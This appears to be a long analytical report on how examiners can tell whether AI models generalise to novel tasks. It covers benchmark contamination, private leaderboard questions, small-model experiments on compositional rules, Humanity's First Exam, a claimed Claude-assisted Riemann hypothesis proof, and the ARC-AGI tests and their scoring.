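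Examiners can write questions after a model's training has ended, so the exact questions can't have been in its training data. But new questions may still be of a familiar kind, as they often are in each year's mathematics olympiad. Examiners also need to know when training ended, including any later updates, and they can't rely on the same questions being new to later models whose training data include them.

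The third approach is to alter familiar questions and compare a model's scores on the two versions. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of published problems but only 60% after an examiner changes the numbers and names. The drop suggests that the model relied on details of the originals. The altered problems could also be harder, so the examiner should test people on both versions too. If the scores stay level, the model can handle those particular changes, but its developer may have trained it on similar changes.

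A researcher with access to the training data can change the data while keeping the test the same, as Udandarao and colleagues did when they removed training images similar to those in the test. This gives the clearest evidence, because the researcher knows what the model has not seen. But each change requires training a new model, which is too expensive for outsiders to do with the largest systems.

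### A leaderboard moves to private questions

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, and in 2026 it moved most of the index to private material. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the private share from 20% to 40%, which it said "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations". After a larger revision in late October, private tests or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* said the change means laboratories cannot train on most of the test.

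That is true of the questions themselves, but a private question is not necessarily an unfamiliar one. The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* show what the 60% consists of:

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long office projects with many source files |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real open-source software |
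| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions without inventing answers |
| CritPt (hard subset) | 10% | Research-level physics problems |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Routine work across several business applications |

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can recall facts, which it can do only if they were in its training data, so the test rewards training on a wide range of facts. In September, Artificial Analysis counted only the solutions to CritPt as held out, so a developer could still have practised on any problems that were public. FrontierCode uses existing open-source projects, and much of their code may have been in a model's pretraining data.

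The revision also changed the rankings. IT之家 reports that the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was 12 points behind the leader on the new version, compared with 3 on the previous one. The site concludes that the private questions removed gains developers had made by optimising for public questions.

The individual results do not establish this. The comparison was between the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with full weights due a few days later. According to IT之家, two of the most striking gaps were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. On HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions worth 10% of the index, Kimi scored 37% and Claude 68%, which accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points between them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, worth 15%, Kimi scored 34%. Claude scored no higher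 than GPT-6 Astra's leading 63%, so this test accounts for at most another 4.35 points. On the private FrontierCode, a version of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

The new index also gives more weight to long tasks in which a model has to act. The gap between the lowest and highest effort settings of a single model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grew from 20 points to 29. Both settings presumably use the same training data. Memorised answers need little effort, so removing tasks with such answers could widen the gap, but so could adding harder tasks. Contamination may well have helped some models on the old index. Artificial Analysis could measure how much by comparing each model's scores on public and private tasks of the same kind. AutomationBench would suit this because its private tasks are held out from a larger set.

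### New to the system, to its developers, or in its parts

An examiner can use any of three criteria to call a task novel. The simplest is that the task is new to the system. Checking this requires access to the training data and a stated description of the task, such as "sums with a 7 in the hundreds place". This criterion suits small experiments where the researcher controls both. An outsider can rarely show that a task meets it for a leading language model.

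Chollet's stricter criterion is that the task must be new to the developers too. An examiner can come close to enforcing this by secretly inventing a new kind of task after training has ended, so it is the more practical criterion for systems whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. But a task that is new to the developers may still be familiar to the model, because no one at a laboratory has read everything in a dataset taken from the web. Each kind of task can also be used only once, because developers can prepare for the next test after seeing the first.

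The third criterion is that the solution cannot be derived from parts the system already knows. Taken literally, this excludes almost everything people regard as creative, since a new proof or recipe mostly combines known steps. It also excludes base-eight addition for anyone who knows how to carry and what a base is. An invented operation whose results come from a table of random numbers would meet the criterion, but nobody could work out those results without seeing the table, so the test would measure only how well the system takes in what it is shown.

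The third criterion is more useful when treated as a matter of degree, as in Chollet's generalisation difficulty. An examiner who can't calculate that difficulty can still vary it, for instance by combining two, then three, then four common parts in ways the developers have not seen. If a model's success rate falls sharply as the number of parts grows, the model probably relies on having seen similar combinations. If the rate does not fall sharply, familiarity with the parts alone can't explain the model's success.

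## Whether trained models apply rules beyond their training data

Researchers who train small models from scratch can leave a combination, a length or a whole kind of task out of the training data, then test the model on it. These experiments predate today's language models, and their results depend heavily on how varied the training data are.

### Early tests and the diversity threshold

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, the best-known early test of whether networks apply rules beyond their training data, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). A network reads a command such as "walk left twice" and writes out the actions: turn left, walk, turn left, walk. A few rules generate all of the roughly 21,000 commands. After training on a random 80% of them, networks got nearly all the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on data in which "jump" appeared only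 on its own, while the other verbs appeared in many combinations. These networks got about 1% of the new commands containing "jump" right. When the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got about 20% right.

Someone who knows what "twice" does to "walk" can understand "jump twice" as soon as they learn "jump". Training did not require the networks to combine "jump" with other words, because a rule that treated "jump" as a complete command fitted all their data.

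Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how much variety a model needs, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each of their tasks has a hidden list of weights w. The model sees several inputs x with their outputs, y = w·x plus some noise, and has to predict the output for a new x. It can do this in two ways. One is to remember the weight lists from training and average them, giving more influence to those that fit the examples:

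ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works out the weights from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Models trained on few tasks behaved as if they were using a memorised list of those tasks' weights, and they did badly on new tasks. At around 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ training tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), models switched to something close to ridge regression and could handle weights that were not in their training data. Using the memorised list would still have been the best strategy on the training tasks, so the models generalised better than their training rewarded. However, the new weights came from the same bell curve as the old ones, so the new tasks were of a familiar kind.

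Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. They trained small language models from scratch to transform short strings of letters with two operations, one that shifts each letter along the alphabet and one that rearranges the letters. The models were almost perfect on familiar sequences of operations but got almost nothing right on a sequence they had not practised. They also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training, and scored lower when the format of the prompt changed. Sometimes a model wrote sensible steps and then a wrong answer. A little extra training on the missing sequence quickly fixed the problem. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that the extra training had widened the training distribution without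 teaching the model to reason.

However, the experiment used only two operations, so the models had very few sequences to learn from. If variety pushes a model towards a general rule, this training data provided little of that pressure.

### Learning the rule or the usual pairing

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the diversity of the training data directly and examined the effect inside the models. Their main task uses two patterns. In ABA, the third token (a word or piece of a word) repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The model receives one complete example and the first two tokens of another, which it must complete in the same pattern.

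Most of Li and Webb's models were transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. Transformers have attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found three heads that turned the third token into a marker for "A" or "B", regardless of which token it was. To check that the model used this marker, they swapped the average internal activity for A with that for B, without changing the text. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gave the answer that the other pattern would require.

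The flip rate was near zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000 or more. It also rose with vocabulary size, from zero with 50 tokens to nearly 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% when the models had two patterns to learn and 95% when they had ten. The models with 100 tokens and two patterns still answered new prompts correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that they lacked the marker. Many of these small-vocabulary models developed the marker if training continued long after they had begun answering correctly.

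Li and Webb also gave tokens habitual roles. To illustrate with everyday words, suppose that in training animals only fill role A and colours only fill role B. A model could then learn the shortcut of copying the fourth word if the third is an animal and the fifth if the third is a colour. The real rule is to copy the fourth word if the third matches the first, and otherwise to copy the fifth.

| Case | Example | Next two words | Rule's answer | Shortcut's answer |
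|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ABA | dog red dog | cat blue | cat | cat |
| Training, ABB | dog red red | cat blue | blue | blue |
| Reversed, ABA | red dog red | blue cat | blue | cat |
| Reversed, ABB | red dog dog | blue cat | cat | blue |

The shortcut and the rule give the same answers throughout training. Once colours take the place of animals, the rule still works but the shortcut is always wrong. When Li and Webb ran this reversal, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed if every token had had a fixed role in training, while models with larger vocabularies passed. This is likely because the roles of 100 tokens are easy to memorise, whereas with 10,000 tokens, comparing the tokens is simpler than memorising their roles.

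The reversal does not detect every shortcut. A model could also choose whichever of the last two words is in the same category as the third word, which gives the right answer in all four rows without checking for repetition. This shortcut would fail on "red dog red" followed by "cat horse", where neither word is a colour. The models in the experiment may have used a similar shortcut. When every token had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero, yet the models with larger vocabularies still passed the reversed test.

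The network's design mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling abstract roles, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or above. A plain network with no attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps. This fits Sutton's advice to let a general method learn from data instead of building in structure. But more data is not necessarily enough, because a model can still learn the shortcut from a large dataset in which every word keeps to its usual role.

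### Reusing familiar steps

Besides variety, breaking an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces can push a model towards a general rule. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) analyse this approach mathematically in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. A model that has learned to translate English to French and French to German can translate English to German by writing down the French in between, even if it has never seen that pair, because each step is in-distribution.

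If a task has T steps and each step produces k tokens, they prove that

error on the whole task ≤ c · k · (error on step 1 + … + error on step T)

where c is a constant that does not depend on T. The risk still adds up over a long task, but there is no further penalty for the combination being new. The proof relies on each written state containing everything the next step needs.

For the experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on strings made from six symbols. There were five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, remove duplicates and rotate. Some models learned to write out each intermediate string and others to give only the final answer. These are their scores on new problems:

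| Steps in the problem | Writes steps, trained on 1-step problems | Writes steps, trained on 3-step problems | Answer only, trained on 3-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 99% | 76% |
| 5 | 63% | 96% | 30% |
| 7 | 36% | 89% | 11% |
| 9 | 22% | 79% | 5% |

They also ran a version of the "jump" test, in which one operation appeared in training only by itself, never in a longer chain. On nine-step problems, the models that wrote out their steps scored 67% to 87%, depending on the operation, while those that gave only an answer scored 2% to 10%.

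The scores fall faster than they would if every step were equally hard. A model that gets 99.3% of three-step problems right should get about 98% of nine-step problems right (0.993³), but it got 79%. The later steps were probably less familiar, since long chains have longer lists of remaining operations and, after several duplications, longer strings. Liang and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to the bound for steps that differ from those in training. Writing out the steps therefore reduces the problem of generalisation from the whole task to the single step, but does not remove it.

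Accuracy also depends on what the model writes down. When Liang and colleagues left the current input and the remaining operations out of the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

These results seem to contradict Zhao and colleagues' findings, but the experiments differ in several ways. Qwen3-4B had already been trained on a lot of text, probably including many explanations of how to reverse or rotate a list, and its training for the experiment covered every operation. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained from scratch. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them explains the different results.

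### Hiding what a step does not need

Everything in a written chain of thought stays visible, so the model may come to rely on the wrong part. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of showing a model the same calculations, using nested arithmetic problems that keep only the last digit of each result. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) goes from 2 to 4, then to 16, which becomes 6, and then to 7. One model read all the working so far at every step. The other started a new context for each subproblem, saw only that context, and passed back only the answer.

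On problems like those in training, both models were nearly perfect given enough data. The longest working in training was 595 tokens. Beyond that, the results separated:

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Separate pages | Entire working visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
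| Over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, 10% is about what guessing would achieve.

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to shortcuts. In training, the answer to an inner subproblem may often equal the final answer, so a model with access to both may learn to copy one into the other. A preference for short rules makes this worse. Suppose a learner has to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and trains on every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two can be shorter than a rule that counts, so the learner picks the list and wrongly rejects 000111. Legg and Hutter treat a preference for short explanations as part of intelligence, but in this example it leads the learner to the wrong rule.

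The paper also proves a more general result. Suppose the learner finds a rule for the entire working that is shorter than any rule that fits the data using only the relevant page. Then it answers at least one subproblem from training correctly in its original setting but differently when it sees that subproblem alone.

Separate pages prevent such shortcuts by hiding the material they depend on. However, someone has to mark where each subproblem begins and ends, and the training data here contained those marks. The guarantee also covers only subproblems that appeared in training. At more than five times the training length, some pages were longer than any seen in training, and accuracy dropped to 76%.

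Shortcuts may not fully explain why models fail on long inputs. Longer texts also put tokens at positions where the model saw none in training, which can cause errors by itself. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) corrected for this by varying the position numbers during training. Their models had only about a million parameters, which made more than 1,700 training runs feasible. In one task, the model reads a string of nested brackets and has to give the path to the most deeply nested pair.

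Models trained without the middle range of depths were right on those depths 81% of the time when they gave only an answer, and 98% of the time when they wrote out steps. Accuracy fell to 4% when the content of the steps was replaced with dots, so the extra length alone did not help. Writing out steps raised accuracy from 51% to only 67% when the greatest depths were held back. It lowered accuracy from 40% to 22% when the shallowest were held back, because shallower strings needed more steps than any in training. When these models wrote out steps, they handled missing depths within the range of training much better than depths outside it.

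### How far the small experiments apply to frontier models

The percentages from these experiments do not apply to frontier models, the most capable systems available, because the vocabulary size at which a small network starts comparing tokens, or the length at which it starts guessing, depends on the task and the training. Failures in small models are especially weak evidence about large ones, since a bigger model with more varied data may be past a threshold that the small one never reached. Successes are more informative because they show that ordinary training can produce a rule that still works when the data changes, so it is wrong to say that such networks can only match surface patterns.

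There is also some evidence that small models and large pretrained language models share mechanisms. Researchers had already found attention heads that mark abstract roles in large pretrained models before Li and Webb trained small models from scratch that developed such heads. The match is only partial, because the large models apply the rule to new examples with two further kinds of head that the small models did not develop. Li and Webb suggest that developing these might require more rules and more uncertainty about which one applies.

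Frontier models train on varied data, but this helps them learn a general rule for a task only if the data varies within that task. A model may have trained on millions of programs and still have seen a particular type of invoice only with the supplier's name above the customer's. On that type of invoice, it is in the same position as the model that has only seen animals in role A.

Outsiders cannot repeat the training experiments on frontier models, but they can use the same tests. They can swap the usual roles in a question, or take a subproblem that a model solved inside a long piece of work and give it to the model alone. If the answer changes, that would show that it depends on the surrounding context, whatever the training data contained. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the model on both versions.

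The theory also leaves out much of how frontier models are trained. Liang and colleagues cover models that learn from correct written steps, and exclude reinforcement learning and search at answer time. Both could help a model find a general method, or a more elaborate shortcut that its checker does not detect.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests frontier models on questions and slightly altered versions of them. Its 544 questions come in families of four, each built from a single original. The questions are new, need no specialist knowledge, and are meant to be easy for most people. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

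Kelly and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Those five averaged 85.8% on the score that requires a model to succeed consistently across a family of questions. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

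For the best models, this drop is weaker evidence of brittle rules than it may seem. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time. Occasional slips could therefore account for most of the drop, even if changing the question made no difference. The larger gaps among weaker models matter more to anyone relying on those models, but occasional slips may also explain part of those gaps.

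The selection of questions also affects the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if, in May or June 2026, at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore tests known weaknesses rather than sampling everyday questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that frontier models improved significantly on the exam over the following six months.

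Most of the errors probably came from misperceiving images rather than failing to apply a rule. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols. With the neon sign, a model might correctly pick out the third letter of each word but misjudge its colour, applying the right rule to the wrong input. A question about a picture can also go wrong through bad counting or a forgotten instruction, so the category alone does not identify the cause. If the model were given a written list of the letters and their colours, a correct answer would show that it had misperceived the sign, and another wrong answer would show that it had failed to follow the instruction.

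A perception failure can still be a failure to generalise, and someone who defines AGI by breadth would count it against a model whether or not it is one. But it is weak evidence of whether the model can apply a learned rule in an unfamiliar setting, which is what the experiments with animals and colours test.

### Research mathematics as evidence of novelty

Unsolved problems are at the other extreme, because a model cannot have memorised a correct solution from a published answer if none exists. However, a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which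 was useful but not new mathematics.

The most striking case so far is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have a real part of 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

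Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Experts had already reviewed the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a further check by the researcher Sutherland found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis itself.

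Machines have therefore verified the proof about as thoroughly as they can, but people do not yet understand it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports Alpöge's view that the proof is far too long for any human to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for a solution requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. None of this casts much doubt on the proof's correctness, but it makes the originality of the ideas harder to judge.

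The proof does well on two of the previous section's three criteria for novelty and less clearly on the third. It was new to the system, unless an unknown proof was hidden in the training data. It was also new to the developers, who could not have prepared the model with an answer that nobody had. But it drew on known parts. HeadTopics describes the breakthrough of 15 November as a combination of several existing mathematical methods. Still, a valid argument on this scale required far more than one unfamiliar combination. The proof is much stronger evidence than a high score on a new olympiad paper that an AI system can take part in work well beyond the solutions in its training data.

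It is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the research towards a promising approach, and he worked with the model for months. He also gave Claude a great deal of credit. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one specific contribution, a suggestion about how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts. He also admitted that he had only partly mastered some of the mathematics, which makes it less likely that he supplied those parts himself. Lean can't be used to check his account of who contributed what, because it only verifies that the steps are valid. The account comes from him alone, and he works for the company that makes Claude and announced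 the result around the time of the company's stock market debut.

A single success also doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Mint reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Formal mathematics suits a long search because a checker can reject every invalid argument, however plausible it looks. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case for a related reason. The proof could therefore reflect a very good search method in a field with exact feedback, and the same system might do much worse where nobody can check the intermediate steps.

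When Elon Musk described the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. NDTV (2026) also quotes a reader's answer that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. LeCun's example concerns a different kind of generalisation and does not make the proof any less new. A driver has to apply practice on some roads to whatever happens on others, where a mistake can injure someone before any checker has rejected it.

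## The ARC tests from 2019 to 2026

Outsiders can't remove a skill from a frontier model's training data to see whether the model works it out anyway, so they have to invent tasks they expect to be new to it. Chollet's ARC tests are the most sustained attempt to do this. He and ARC Prize have released three versions, each meant to be easy for ordinary people and hard for the AI systems of its time.

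### Grid puzzles and program search

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the version from 2019, shows between two and six pairs of input and output grids. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Suppose that in the first pair a red block floats near the top of the input and rests on the bottom row of the output. In the second pair a blue block and a green block fall in the same way, and the blue one lands on top of the green one. The test-taker gets a new input, perhaps with a yellow L-shape hanging over a grey square, and has to fill in every cell of the output. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives gravity, completing a pattern and removing everything but the largest structure as examples of rules. Each puzzle has a different rule. People take about 30 seconds on average.

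Anyone can download the training puzzles and a public evaluation set, with their answers. Official scores come from hidden puzzles. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a set that is only semi-private, because the questions have to be sent to the developers' servers. It keeps a fully private set for its competitions.

The first successful method was brute-force search. In the 2020 competition, which drew 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. A program of this kind might try rotating a grid, recolouring it or letting its objects fall, and keep any sequence that turned every example input into its output. With 100 operations there are a million three-step sequences, which a computer can check quickly, but a trillion six-step ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, brute-force search remained the dominant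 approach for three years.

Larger language models did not help much at first. *ARC-AGI-2*, the 2025 paper on the second version, reports a best score of around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Scores were far lower when models had to answer directly, rising only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o.

Language models were more useful for writing programs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached about 50% on public puzzles by having GPT-4o write around 8,000 candidate programs for each puzzle and revise some based on their output. If each program independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being correct, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 8,000 is correct, and testing them on the puzzle's example pairs rules out most of the wrong ones. The winning team in the 2024 competition scored 53.5% on the private set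 with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering.

### The o3 result

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024).

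TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, puts the cost of the higher score at roughly $2,000 per puzzle but does not explain the estimate. The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested had trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. This was not contamination, because those puzzles are meant for training and the hidden ones had different rules. But o3 had practised on the format, whereas a person can solve the puzzles without having seen one before. The result therefore shows that o3 could work out new rules of a familiar kind, which GPT-4o mostly could not do when answering directly.

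### ARC-AGI-2 and training on the format

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the slogan "Scale is not enough". The new version kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder to find. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. In trials, more than 400 untrained people took an average of about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as for ARC-AGI-1.

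Scores started again near the bottom, with o3 at about 3%, but they rose quickly. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified these results:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | about $30 |

In a refinement loop, the system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to improve it. Poetiq, which built this one, raised Gemini's score by 23 percentage points without changing the model's weights, at nearly 40 times the cost. TBPN Digest dates the saturation of ARC-AGI-2 to models released in November and December 2025. That seems slightly early, since the best verified score was still 54%, but models saturated the test soon afterwards. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*,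 an independent researcher who writes as mvakde says that language models have saturated both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize believes training aimed at the puzzles, deliberate or not, contributed to this. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-like puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of such puzzles, the model is likely to have practised something similar to a hidden test puzzle. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

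This shows that the model was trained on ARC data, but its developers may not have targeted the test, because copies and discussions of the puzzles are widely available online. ARC Prize acknowledges it does not know how much this exposure helped.

mvakde goes further and argues that language models are learning to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general. If training had given them general reasoning, he writes, a model that did well on ARC-AGI-1 would automatically have done well on ARC-AGI-2. But people also find ARC-AGI-2 much slower going, so a lower score on it is what one would expect from a general reasoner of limited ability. A fall to about 3% does suggest that o3's skill was fragile. mvakde also notes that models without training in reasoning remained in single digits on ARC-AGI-2, so larger next-word predictors alone did not produce the gains.

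### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing in a game explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen. In its prompt, ARC Prize told AI models only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to reply.

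The first level of each game is an easy introduction. Later levels combine what the player has learned, so someone who passes the first by luck will usually get stuck. ARC Prize also ran a program that pressed keys at random for a million steps, to make sure it could not win any level after the first. The games use only core knowledge, with no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and are designed not to resemble existing video games.

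Only 25 of the games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less. This was a response to the grid puzzles, where public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. Keeping most of the games private also limits what outsiders can check. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, reports results only for the 183 levels of the public games, since the other games are closed to general academic use.

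ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to test whether people could play the games, and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two completed every level at the first attempt. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person would probably fail some of them.

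### How the games are scored

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. The level is worth

S = (h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. If it doesn't complete the level, it gets nothing. Each level counts in proportion to its number, so a game with n levels is worth

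E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Suppose a game has five levels. An AI matches people on the first three, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. An AI can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, but the extra credit can't make up for levels it never completed. The final score is the average over all games.

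ARC Prize squared the ratio to penalise systems that try everything. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a quadratic penalty on exploration and contrasts it with reasoning, which doesn't lower the score however long it takes. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation had hoped that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

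ARC Prize changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best of the ten testers. The revised paper of April 2026 uses roughly the median of those who completed the level, which is easier to match. The best model score at launch was 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) in the first version of the paper and 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) in the revision.

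### From under 1% to 62.7%

About five weeks after ARC-AGI-3 launched, scores were still very low, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of their games and identifies three common reasons for failure. One is that the models often noticed what an action did without working out why it mattered. In one game, Opus saw that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy a pattern. Another is that the models mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

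They also sometimes won without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake did no harm there, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. This is a clear example of a rule that fits the training data, here the first level, but fails on the next case.

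Some of the difficulty lay in the set-up rather than the models. Before launch, researchers at Duke University had built a harness that let a model run code to search its record of earlier moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. ARC Prize concluded that the models could perceive the screens well enough, though *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* later claimed that perception governs performance. ARC Prize also concluded that harnesses built for particular games do not carry over to others. The Decoder describes the first game as a known one, but it is not among the three that ARC Prize says the researchers targeted, so the example shows that the harness transferred unevenly rather than not at all.

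Scores then climbed within months. On ARC Prize's official set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra could have earned its score, for example, by completing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on levels worth about 63% of the total and failing the rest. ARC Prize observed that the strongest models play efficiently once they understand a game, which suggests that the second explanation is closer to the truth.

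### What the two harnesses measure

A game can take hundreds of moves, and the model receives a separate request for each one. In the Standard harness, the model loses anything it did not write down, including the hidden reasoning behind its last move, before it chooses the next one. In the Provider Adapter harness, the next request includes that reasoning in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and the software condenses long conversations (compaction).

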